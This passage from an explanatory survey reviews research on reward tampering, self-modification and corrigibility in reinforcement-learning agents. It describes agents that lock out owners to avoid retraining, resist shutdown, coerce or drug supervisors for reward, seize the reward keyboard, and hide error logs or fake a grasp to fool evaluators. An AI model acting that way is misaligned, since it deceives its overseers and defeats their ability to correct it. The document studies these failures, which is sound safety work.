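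This protection is narrow, because the robot can cover its lens using only its original actions. It could also use them to build a separate machine that holds pictures in front of the camera, since the robot itself would need no new channel. Grounding also holds by definition only for the ideal agents, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee it in practical systems. As a warning, they mention a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an automated process for designing electronic hardware found a solution outside the limits its designers had in mind.

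The robot has some reason not to cover the camera, since it could then no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward function a separate camera would strengthen the incentive to tamper, because the robot could cover that camera and still see with its own.

### Rocks and diamonds

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which superseded the 2018 report, uses causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its rewards and the causal links between them. It also renames several concepts. "RF" stands for reward function, and "TI" for time-inconsistency, which occurs when an agent abandons its earlier plans because the function it maximises has changed.

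| 2018 term | 2019 term |
|---|---|
| Simulation optimisation | Current-RF optimisation |
| Self-corruption aware | TI-considering |
| Self-corruption unaware | TI-ignoring |
| Reward function corruption | RF tampering |
| Observation corruption | RF-input tampering |

The running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The observed reward is

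$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}),$$

where each $\Theta$ is either 1 or −1. Two tiles act as switches that flip these signs when the agent steps on them. At first, the function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but if the agent visits the user's tile, both signs take their intended values.

An optimal signal-maximiser sets both signs to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. A current-RF agent scores its plans with its current reward function, so flipping the signs would not improve its score. A TI-considering agent of this kind avoids both the user and the switches and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring one does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

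The user's tile saves the TI-ignoring agent. A strictly preprogrammed setup would have no such tile, so both current-RF agents would gather rocks.

Another version of the grid allows the agent to tamper with its observations. The agent sees only four tiles to its upper right, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent observes the most reward if it collects four fake diamonds and then visits the goal area. Scoring plans with the current reward function does not prevent this, since the fake diamonds appear in the predicted observations. But the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the fake diamonds, so keeping track of the real ones helps a model predict its observations. A reward based on the model's beliefs about the real diamonds can therefore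 encourage the agent to do the real task.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Everitt and Hutter offer no remedy for a misspecified function in the preprogrammed setup and only a partial one for corrupted observations. Hibbard's approach also depends on specifying the function correctly at the start. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies this need to specify the function by hand as the main drawback of agents that maximise a utility function of the environment's state.

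The agent cannot discover such an error itself. A simulation optimiser in CoastRunners would go round in circles too, because its current reward function gives that plan the highest score. Each target it hit would earn exactly the points it had predicted. Only the designers know that they wanted a race, and after launch they have no channel for telling the agent so. They would have to intervene from outside the setup to replace the function, and the agent might try to prevent this.

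## Corruption of the agent's own program

Designers who find an error in a preprogrammed reward function have to stop the agent or change its program. Hackers, hardware faults and the agent itself can change the program too. Whether the agent tries to prevent such changes depends largely on how it predicts its own future behaviour.

### Two ways of planning ahead

Everitt and Hutter treat a change to the agent like a change to its sensors or its reward function. The agent has a policy $\pi_t$ at each step, and the world turns it into the next one:

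$$\pi_{t+1} = C^{\pi}_{s_t a_t}(\pi_t).$$

The policy corruption function $C^{\pi}$ depends on the current state and the agent's latest action, and it normally leaves the policy unchanged. Ordinary learning does not count as corruption, because a policy already specifies how the agent would respond to every possible history. For example, a robot keeps the same policy when it learns where the dirt is, whereas a Mars rover changes its policy if it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

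The agent can evaluate a policy $\pi$ in two ways:

$$V^{\text{unaware}} = \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid do(\pi_t = \pi_{t+1} = \cdots = \pi)\big), \qquad V^{\text{aware}} = \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid do(\pi_t = \pi)\big).$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that the agent computes the consequences of setting a policy to a certain value. A self-corruption unaware agent computes the consequences of following $\pi$ forever, whatever happens to its program. A self-corruption aware agent computes the consequences of starting with $\pi$, and it expects any later change to its program to persist.

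Suppose a cleaning robot plans ten steps ahead, and its reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step of vacuuming. After two steps, its owner will arrive and install a new function that gives 1 for each step of washing windows and nothing for vacuuming. The robot can keep the owner out by using one step to lock the door.

| Plan | Unaware, scored with the current function | Aware, scored with the current function | Aware, scored by reward signals |
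|---|---|---|---|
| Keep vacuuming | **10** | 2 | **10** |
| Lock the door, then vacuum | 9 | **9** | 9 |

The first two robots use simulation optimisation, so they score their plans with the current reward function. The unaware one expects to keep vacuuming after the update, so locking the door would only waste a step. The aware one expects to spend the last eight steps washing windows, which is worth nothing under its current reward function, so it locks the door.

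The third robot maximises its reward signals. It also expects to wash windows, but it lets the owner in because it will receive a reward of 1 for each step. If the update instead made it ignore its rewards and park in a corner, where it earned nothing, it would get only 2 by leaving the door open, so it would lock the door. Everitt and Hutter therefore conclude that an aware signal-maximiser protects its drive for reward but not its reward function. It may still resist a change to its reward function if the new one gives less reward. If washing windows earned only 0.5 per step, leaving the door open would be worth 6, and the robot would lock it.

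### What an agent would do to itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved general results of this kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. This exaggerates real agents' ability to modify themselves, but a proof that an agent will not misuse the ability is more convincing as a result. They judge agents by the original utility function, $u_1$, and compare three ways of planning.

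| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either | Gives itself an easier goal |
| Ignorant (unaware) | The current one | The current one | Damages itself |
| Realistic (aware) | The current one | Whichever it will have at the time | Resists correction |

A hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1. This gives it a total utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. In one example, an agent that earns reward for winning at chess discovers a bug in the text interface it uses to submit moves. The bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to "return 1", after which all moves are equally good.

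Everitt and colleagues proved that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the program they install. It has no reason to damage itself deliberately, but it will not go out of its way to avoid damage. For example, it will take the shortest route to the dirt even if that route passes a magnet that would wipe its memory.

For realistic agents, the theorem states that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later installs will also choose optimal actions, as judged by $u_1$. Suppose the agent were about to install a program that would act worse than the old one after some percept. Keeping the old program would be better after that percept and at least as good after all others. Every percept has positive probability under the model, so keeping the old program has a strictly higher expected utility. An optimal agent would therefore not install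 the new one. It may still install a faster program that behaves the same way.

Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. That result is weaker than the new theorem, which covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, but they may still choose another optimal policy that does modify itself.

The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that modifications do not directly affect its percepts. It does not protect the inputs to the utility function. A realistic chess-playing agent keeps its utility function, but if that function returns the latest reward, the agent may still rewrite the chessboard program to send it a reward of 1.

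### Self-protection or correction

Realistic agents are a good choice only if $u_1$ is right. If it is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace $u_1$. The agent may also undo useful parts of its own design. If it is supposed to learn by updating its utility function, it may install a program that stops learning, because learning would make later versions pursue something other than $u_1$. If its designers make it explore by taking occasional random actions, it may remove them because they lower its expected utility.

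Unaware agents accept corrections, but they accept a hacker's changes as readily as their owner's. They also have no reason to improve their own software or hardware, because they do not consider that doing so would improve their future policy. Everitt and Hutter point out that an unaware agent will let someone make it aware, whereas an aware agent will resist becoming unaware. A hacker could therefore give an unaware agent a new goal and make it aware at the same time, and the agent would then resist its owner's attempts to repair it.

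A rough calculation shows when each type of agent is preferable. Suppose the original reward function has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an attack or accident has a 2% chance of ruining it if the agent doesn't defend it. An aware agent that defends its reward function perfectly ends up with the right one 90% of the time. An unaware agent whose owner corrects every original error does so 98% of the time. The aware agent is better if attacks or accidents are more likely than original errors. With the figures above, it is also better if the owner misses more than about 82% of the errors. Everitt and colleagues (2019) likewise say the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

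That paper also notes that these predictions assume a private reward function, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An aware agent may also alter its function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful about the world. An unaware agent has no such reason, because it plans as if it would never see its future reward functions.

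Researchers use "corrigibility" to mean more than accepting changes. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses a button, and it neither prevents nor causes the press. It also ensures that any new agents it creates are corrigible. An unaware agent can fail this last condition, because correcting its reward function may not change the reward functions of helpers it has built. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging one may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

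*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more pessimistic result for worlds with a shutdown action, which brings zero reward forever, and a tampering action, which fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises discounted reward meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every such world. This is a serious obstacle for signal-maximisers, but less clearly one for simulation optimisers, because the tampering action attracts only an agent that counts the altered rewards.

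Designers of model-free agents may make this choice without realising it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, so it is usually unaware. On-policy algorithms, such as SARSA, learn from the actions the agent takes next, including any it takes after its program changes. Everitt and Hutter think these algorithms are aware in at least some settings, but they cite only one small test environment as evidence.

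### Mortal agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau also studied agents that have a delusion box and can lose their programs. As part of each action, the agent proposes its next program, but the inner environment determines which program will run and can "kill" the agent by replacing its program with another.

They compare the reward-maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically. As long as the reward-maximiser keeps its program, it can set the box to give it a reward of 1. If it loses its program, its reward drops to 0. Its reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility. If hiding would preserve the program for 100 steps and cleaning for only 40, both agents score these plans at 100 and 40, and both hide.

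The argument needs three special conditions:

- The only possible replacement is a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can still see the true reward in the rest of its observation, so using the box does not hide any information about threats.
- Both agents already know how their environment works.

The first condition matters most. If the replacement program also set the box to 1, the reward-maximiser would lose nothing by the change, while the survival agent would lose all its future utility. A broken computer resembles the simpleton because it cannot operate a delusion box, and so does a program that an owner installs to stop the agent from using the box. By this argument, a reward-maximiser has a reason to resist the correction its owner would want to make.

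Ring and Orseau expect agents that have to learn about their environment to eventually behave in the same way. However, a survival agent may stop learning too early. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take the action again, so it will not find out if the danger passes.

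The other agents face a harder choice. Using the box would leave a goal-seeking agent blind to threats, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent also needs information to survive, but new information causes prediction errors. A knowledge-seeking agent protects its program too, because it needs the program to choose informative actions. But it does not become a mere survival agent, because it gains nothing from surviving unless it also learns.

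Even these mortal agents are not fully part of their world, because an infinitely fast computer outside it runs their code. Orseau and Ring later described an agent that is only a collection of bits inside the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this theory captures all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt that it is useful because it assumes so little.

### Missing probability as death

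AIXI can take the possibility of its own death into account without having a model of its program. This is because its hypotheses are semimeasures, which resemble probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If a hypothesis gives a 70% chance of seeing a clean floor next and a 20% chance of seeing a dirty one, the loss is the remaining 10%. AIXI's class includes such hypotheses because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will keep producing percepts forever, so no general method can remove the programs that stop.

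In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy determines each action from a history that ends with a percept. They prove that a value-maximising agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. This 0 follows from adding up only the rewards that arrive, so nobody has to program it into the agent.

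Adding the same number to every reward normally does not change an agent's preferences, but here it can. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either earn 0.6 per step forever or take an action that is certain to kill it. With the return scaled as before, living is worth 0.6 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.4 but dying is still worth 0, so it kills itself. Martin and colleagues proved that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that is certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available. If no reward is negative, it avoids such actions, provided some other action has a positive value. Designers can keep the shift from changing the agent's choice by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

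Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, without anyone having to specify a trigger. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and need a safe way to end its operation. A delusion box would also weaken the measure. If rewards range from −1 to 0, an agent that can set all its future rewards to 0 has nothing to gain from dying.

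AIXI also has to estimate how likely it is to die, and its survival biases the evidence. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10% chance of death at every step. After the agent survives 20 steps, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the agent gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 11%, even if it is true. Only the agent's death could favor the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the history it experiences, even in a computable environment that does carry a risk of death.

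AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never walks off a cliff, it never gets the evidence of survival that would lower the probability it assigns to dying from the fall. An agent becomes overconfident when it has repeatedly taken risks and happened to survive.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A hypothesis may stop producing predictions for reasons that have nothing to do with damage to the agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure then represents a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which distribute the missing probability in different ways. The Choquet integral gives the lowest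 expected utility over this set:

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \mathbb{E}_p(u),$$

where $\mathrm{Core}(\nu)$ contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it.

This recovers AIXI's usual value when no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst possible future then gives a reward of 0 at every step, so it has the same value as death. An agent with the usual reward range therefore behaves the same under both interpretations.

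The interpretations can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment, in which action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

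$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so action 1 is better. The Choquet integral instead assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1, at every step after the predictions stop. The value $W$ of always taking action 2 then satisfies

$$W = \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12W\right)+\tfrac12\times 1,$$

which gives $W = 4/3$, so action 2 is better.

Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the possible rewards 0 and 1. Action 2 is now worth 1/3 and action 1 is worth 0 under either interpretation. This reverses the preference of the agent that treats the missing probability as death, but the Choquet agent's preference stays the same because both of its values fall by exactly 1. Its worst case always shifts with its other rewards, so it lacks the sensitivity to the reward range that Martin and colleagues discovered.

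For the same reason, a Choquet integral cannot represent an agent that prefers death to the worst way its life could continue. If a history ends, the integral always gives it the utility of its worst possible continuation. This rules out both the death-seeking agent with negative rewards and an agent whose designers want it to rank a peaceful shutdown between the worst and best futures. Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of AIXI can represent both agents, because it lets designers assign a utility directly to every history that ends. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future have little effect on utility.

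The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If the utility function and the semimeasure can be approximated from below by a program, so can the Choquet value. The same does not always hold for the usual value when rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that not knowing what comes next does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which in effect ignores hypotheses once they stop making predictions. This would avoid the pessimism, but the agent would also ignore any chance of death that the missing probability represented.

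## Reward given directly by a human

A person with a reward button can notice tricks that a preprogrammed function would keep rewarding, and can correct an agent that has misunderstood its task. Everitt and Hutter still view this setup mostly negatively, because it replaces the two problems that were hardest to fix in a preprogrammed function with closely related ones.

The first improvement is that the reward depends on what the person observes instead of what the agent observes, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting its own sensors. For the cleaning robot that plans ten steps ahead in a half-clean room, covering its camera brought 9 with a preprogrammed function, while cleaning brought 7.4. If its owner instead watches the room and gives a reward equal to the share of the floor that looks clean, covering the camera brings only $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, because the owner still sees the dirt.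 Cleaning is then the better plan.

The second improvement is that there is no coded reward function to misspecify, because the owner only has to recognise a clean floor rather than define one in advance.

However, the robot could also spend two steps sweeping the dirt under a rug. The owner would then see a spotless floor for the other eight steps, so the plan would earn $2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 1 = 9$. The robot no longer has a reason to fool its own camera, but it now has an equally strong reason to fool its owner.

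### The signal, the person and the person's view

The reward signal is as vulnerable to tampering as before. If the reward button is on the robot's head, for example, the robot can press it by banging its head against a wall. Better engineering can protect a button, but Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot that gets around even perfect engineering. The owner gives rewards with a remote control that responds only to the owner's fingerprint and sends the rewards over a secure, encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage instead of tampering with the remote control or the channel. It breaks a record whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward, or if anyone comes too close or cuts off its power.

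In this story, the button works and the owner sees exactly what the robot is doing. They give in to its threat and press thumbs-up because they value a record more than an honest rating. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a person can be a misspecified reward function for their own wishes. The threat would be pointless if the owner were known never to give in, but they would then have to resist every threat the robot could make, including threats to people.

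An agent can also change the person who gives the reward. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that invents a drug to make people approve of anything, then gives its supervisor an unlimited supply. They also imagine an agent that gives its supervisor false memories of a good deed it has not yet been rewarded for.

Finally, the agent can change what the person sees, for instance by slipping stories about its achievements into their news feed. An agent did this in the only real case on Everitt and Hutter's list. It was supposed to grab an object but learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object, which convinced non-expert evaluators. Some people might not mind a staged view if it made them happy. Everitt and Hutter note that far from everyone agrees, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a device that supplies pleasant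 experiences in place of real ones.

Everitt and Hutter's theorem that any perfect score is optimal for a signal-maximiser also holds when a human gives the reward directly. It holds even if the person starts out determined to punish tampering, since the agent may be able to change the person or the signal.

The remedies for preprogrammed reward functions don't work as well when a human gives the reward. Simulation optimisation needs the current reward function, which in this case is in the owner's head. The agent could infer a probability for each function the owner might have, but rewards that may be corrupt often fit several very different functions. Self-corruption awareness would make the agent protect a guess about its owner's wishes that might be wrong. Action-observation grounding limits the agent to its original sensors and controls, but the owner judges by a separate view of the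 world, which the agent can manipulate using those controls.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

So far the agent has known that it could get reward by tampering. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) explains why an agent that did not know this would want to find out. In one example, operators in Oxford judge an agent's work and type its reward at a keyboard. A Bayesian agent with a rich enough environment class will consider at least two models. Both describe the physical world in the same detail, but in one the reward equals the operators' satisfaction, and in the other it equals the number entered at the keyboard.

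As long as the operators type what they think, the two models make the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't change the models' relative weight. Their predictions would differ if the agent, rather than the operators, typed the number. Under the keyboard model, the agent would receive whatever it typed. Under the satisfaction model, it would receive very little, because the operators would be unhappy.

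Cohen and Hutter give no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that $\gamma = 0.99$, and that the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of 10% and the satisfaction model 90%. It can seize the keyboard at once and type 1. If the satisfaction model is right, it earns 0 while it holds the keyboard, and the operators let it go back to work afterwards. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its options are:

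| Plan | Value under the keyboard model | Value under the satisfaction model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seize the keyboard for good | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Seize it for one step, then do whatever works | 1 | $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$ | **0.635** |

The agent thinks the keyboard model is probably wrong, and seizing the keyboard for good would be a terrible bet. The experiment is still its best plan, because it costs one step's reward if the satisfaction model is right and gains 0.4 per step forever if it is wrong. If $p$ is the probability of the keyboard model, the experiment is worthwhile when

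$$p + (1-p)\times 0.6\,\gamma > 0.6, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 1.5%, so under AIXI's prior the agent would experiment even if the keyboard model took six more bits to describe than the satisfaction model. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold falls to 0.15%.

The result depends on the agent losing little reward if the experiment fails. If the operators withheld all reward for 50 steps after a failed attempt, the threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ would rise to 38%. If they never rewarded the agent again, it would be 60%.

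The experiment would succeed. The agent receives whatever number is typed at the keyboard, so it would receive a 1, which would rule out the satisfaction model. A pleased operator who typed 0 by mistake could have the same effect, because only the keyboard model would have predicted that reward. Evidence of this kind can only favour the keyboard model, since that model correctly describes the machine, even though it is not what the designers meant.

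Cohen and Hutter present the argument informally to motivate a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the plausible model under which the plan does worst. In the example, that agent would score the experiment at 0.594 and keep working. They add that one should take the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

### Six assumptions and some replies

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extend the argument to any advanced agent that learns what its goal is from what it observes. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. The argument that the agent will then take control of its reward rests on six assumptions:

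1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical delivery of reward.
4. An experiment that separates this hypothesis from the intended one costs little according to both.
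5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Some agents don't meet all of these assumptions. An agent that has only played chess would violate the third. It has little reason to consider a computer that stores the score, since a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe. A short-sighted agent may decide against the experiment because it gives too little weight to later rewards. In the keyboard example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would need to give the keyboard model a probability of at least 43% for the experiment to be worthwhile. If designers sealed the operator in a room with the agent until the task was over, there might be theoretical grounds for thinking that the agent could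 not reach the reward channel, so the fifth assumption would not apply.

The most common reply is that training an agent with reward does not make reward its goal. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Similarly, an advanced agent could keep learning about the world while its basic goals stayed fixed. Defenders of the argument point to tasks where an agent must learn what earns reward during the task. An agent that gets 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game will do well only if it looks for what earns points and then pursues it, which amounts to deliberately optimising reward.

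This answer shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it will do so in every situation, or that it will trace the points past the game to the computer that stores them. The dispute doesn't arise for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but the argument has a real gap for trained systems. Even critics who raise this objection tend to grant that an agent might still seize the reward channel to stop anyone from using it to change the agent's goals.

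Other critics accept that the agent may interfere with its reward but don't see why disaster should follow. Cohen and Hutter suggest that permanent control of the reward could require control of all existing infrastructure, since people would otherwise try to regain control of the reward. The 2022 paper's researchers wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. This claim goes well beyond the two-model argument and depends heavily on the assumptions about what an advanced agent could achieve against human opposition. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for a similar conclusion on different grounds. They note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective are benign, but argue that pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes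 tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough.

### Evaluators who see only part of the world

A person who cannot see everything an agent does may reward it wrongly, even if the agent never threatens or drugs them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In the simplest form of RLHF, people compare pairs of action sequences, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that function. The algorithm assumes that the evaluators saw everything. Lang and colleagues instead suppose that an evaluator sees only an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the sequence with the higher expected return under that belief, with some random error. Even with unlimited data, the agent then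 learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. The same would be true if the evaluator gave these expected returns directly as rewards.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as it looks to the evaluator. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, counting only the cases where they do, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

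$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is in fact worse. Then $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for the learned policy, so its overestimates are larger, its underestimates are smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call larger overestimates deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by misleading the evaluator. They call smaller underestimates overjustification, because the agent gives up true value while correcting the evaluator's underestimate of it. They prove that, when observations are a deterministic function of the state, a policy of this kind must show at least one of the two.

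The main example is an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. The following numbers are illustrative. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, not trying 0, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −3 because it is harder to repair. If the log is blank, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried, and so values the outcome at −1.5.

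| Agent's choice | True value | Value as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | **1** | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | **1.25** |
| Don't install | 0 | −1.5 |

The agent learns to hide its errors. It would stop hiding them only if the evaluator thought at least two-thirds of blank logs concealed a failure.

More suspicion does not always help. In a second example, the default settings record only errors, so a successful installation leaves a blank log. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves its success but that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose the long log lowers the value of a success from 4 to 3, while a failure is still worth −2. The default settings are then best, with an expected value of 1, compared with 0.5 for the long log and 0 for not installing. But an evaluator who trusts blank logs will also reward an agent that did nothing, and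 one who distrusts them will push the agent towards the long log. With these numbers, no level of trust leads the agent to use the default settings.

Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulations. When the simulated evaluator thought that 90% of blank logs meant success, the agent skipped the installation, and when it thought 10% did, the agent produced the long log. Giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator saw and believed led to the best policy in three of the four cases they report, although they attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the algorithm can learn from the evaluator's choices only an average value for the two kinds of success, not the value of each.

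Where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Modelling those beliefs at all is harder. Lang and colleagues note that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. Their analysis also leaves out agents that describe their own results to the evaluator, as language models routinely do.

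### Helpful assistants that hide information

The agents that hid their errors were maximising how well they appeared to perform, but an assistant that shares its user's goals can also hide information, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Their model is a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with identical effects on the world and on the immediate reward. The human is less informed if the observation they receive could be produced from the other action's observation by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state.

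Some of their results are reassuring. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. So the best assistant switches on the log and reveals its failures, the opposite of what the agent trained by RLHF did. More generally, if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

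An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what the user sees in order to help as much as possible. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. If six are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant deletes the incompatible versions from the list, the user always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires this kind of interference.

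A user who knows how the assistant filters the list learns more from the short list than from the full one, so filtering can help without contradicting the classic result that extra information never hurts a decision-maker. When Emmons and colleagues define interference for whole policies instead of single actions, they find that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. An assistant that can send the user unlimited free messages doesn't need to interfere either, although in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

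They identify two further reasons to interfere. The first is to learn what the user wants. A user choosing between two nearly identical computers reveals little about their tastes, so an assistant might disguise one as a very different model to see which the user picks. The assistant would not have this reason if the user could simply state their preferences.

Human error can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose that one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better, so the user values that option at 4 on average. The user picks the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in value as they see it. With the summary, the user gets $4 \times 0.982 = 3.93$ on average. With the manual, they get $0.5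 \times 1 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 7 \times 0.999 = 3.86$, because they make more mistakes when the options look similar. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, no matter how much the assistant hides. Knowing the policy is a demanding condition, though. A user who doesn't know it can't tell from a shortened list or a blank log whether the assistant has removed bad options or concealed its own failures. Banning the assistant from hiding anything would prevent it from doing either.

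## A reward function learned during operation

In the interactive setup, the reward predictor learns a reward function from a person's data while the agent is running. This gives the agent a function for scoring its plans, which a person with a reward button cannot provide. People can also correct the function after launch, which the preprogrammed setup does not allow.

The data can be of many kinds. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning they are the human's own actions, and in other frameworks they are comparisons between pieces of behaviour or stories about what people value. If $x_{1:t}$ stands for the actions and observations up to step $t$ and $d_{1:t}$ for the data, the reward is

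$$r_t = \mathrm{RP}_t(x_{1:t} \mid d_{1:t}).$$

If the data are plain numbers that the predictor passes on unchanged, this setup is the same as the human reward setup. Everitt and Hutter mostly treat the predictor as a separate module, such as a neural network, because designers can then attach it to almost any learning algorithm. One danger is that a self-improving agent has no reason to improve its predictor as well, and may become able to fool it.

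### How new data correct an agent

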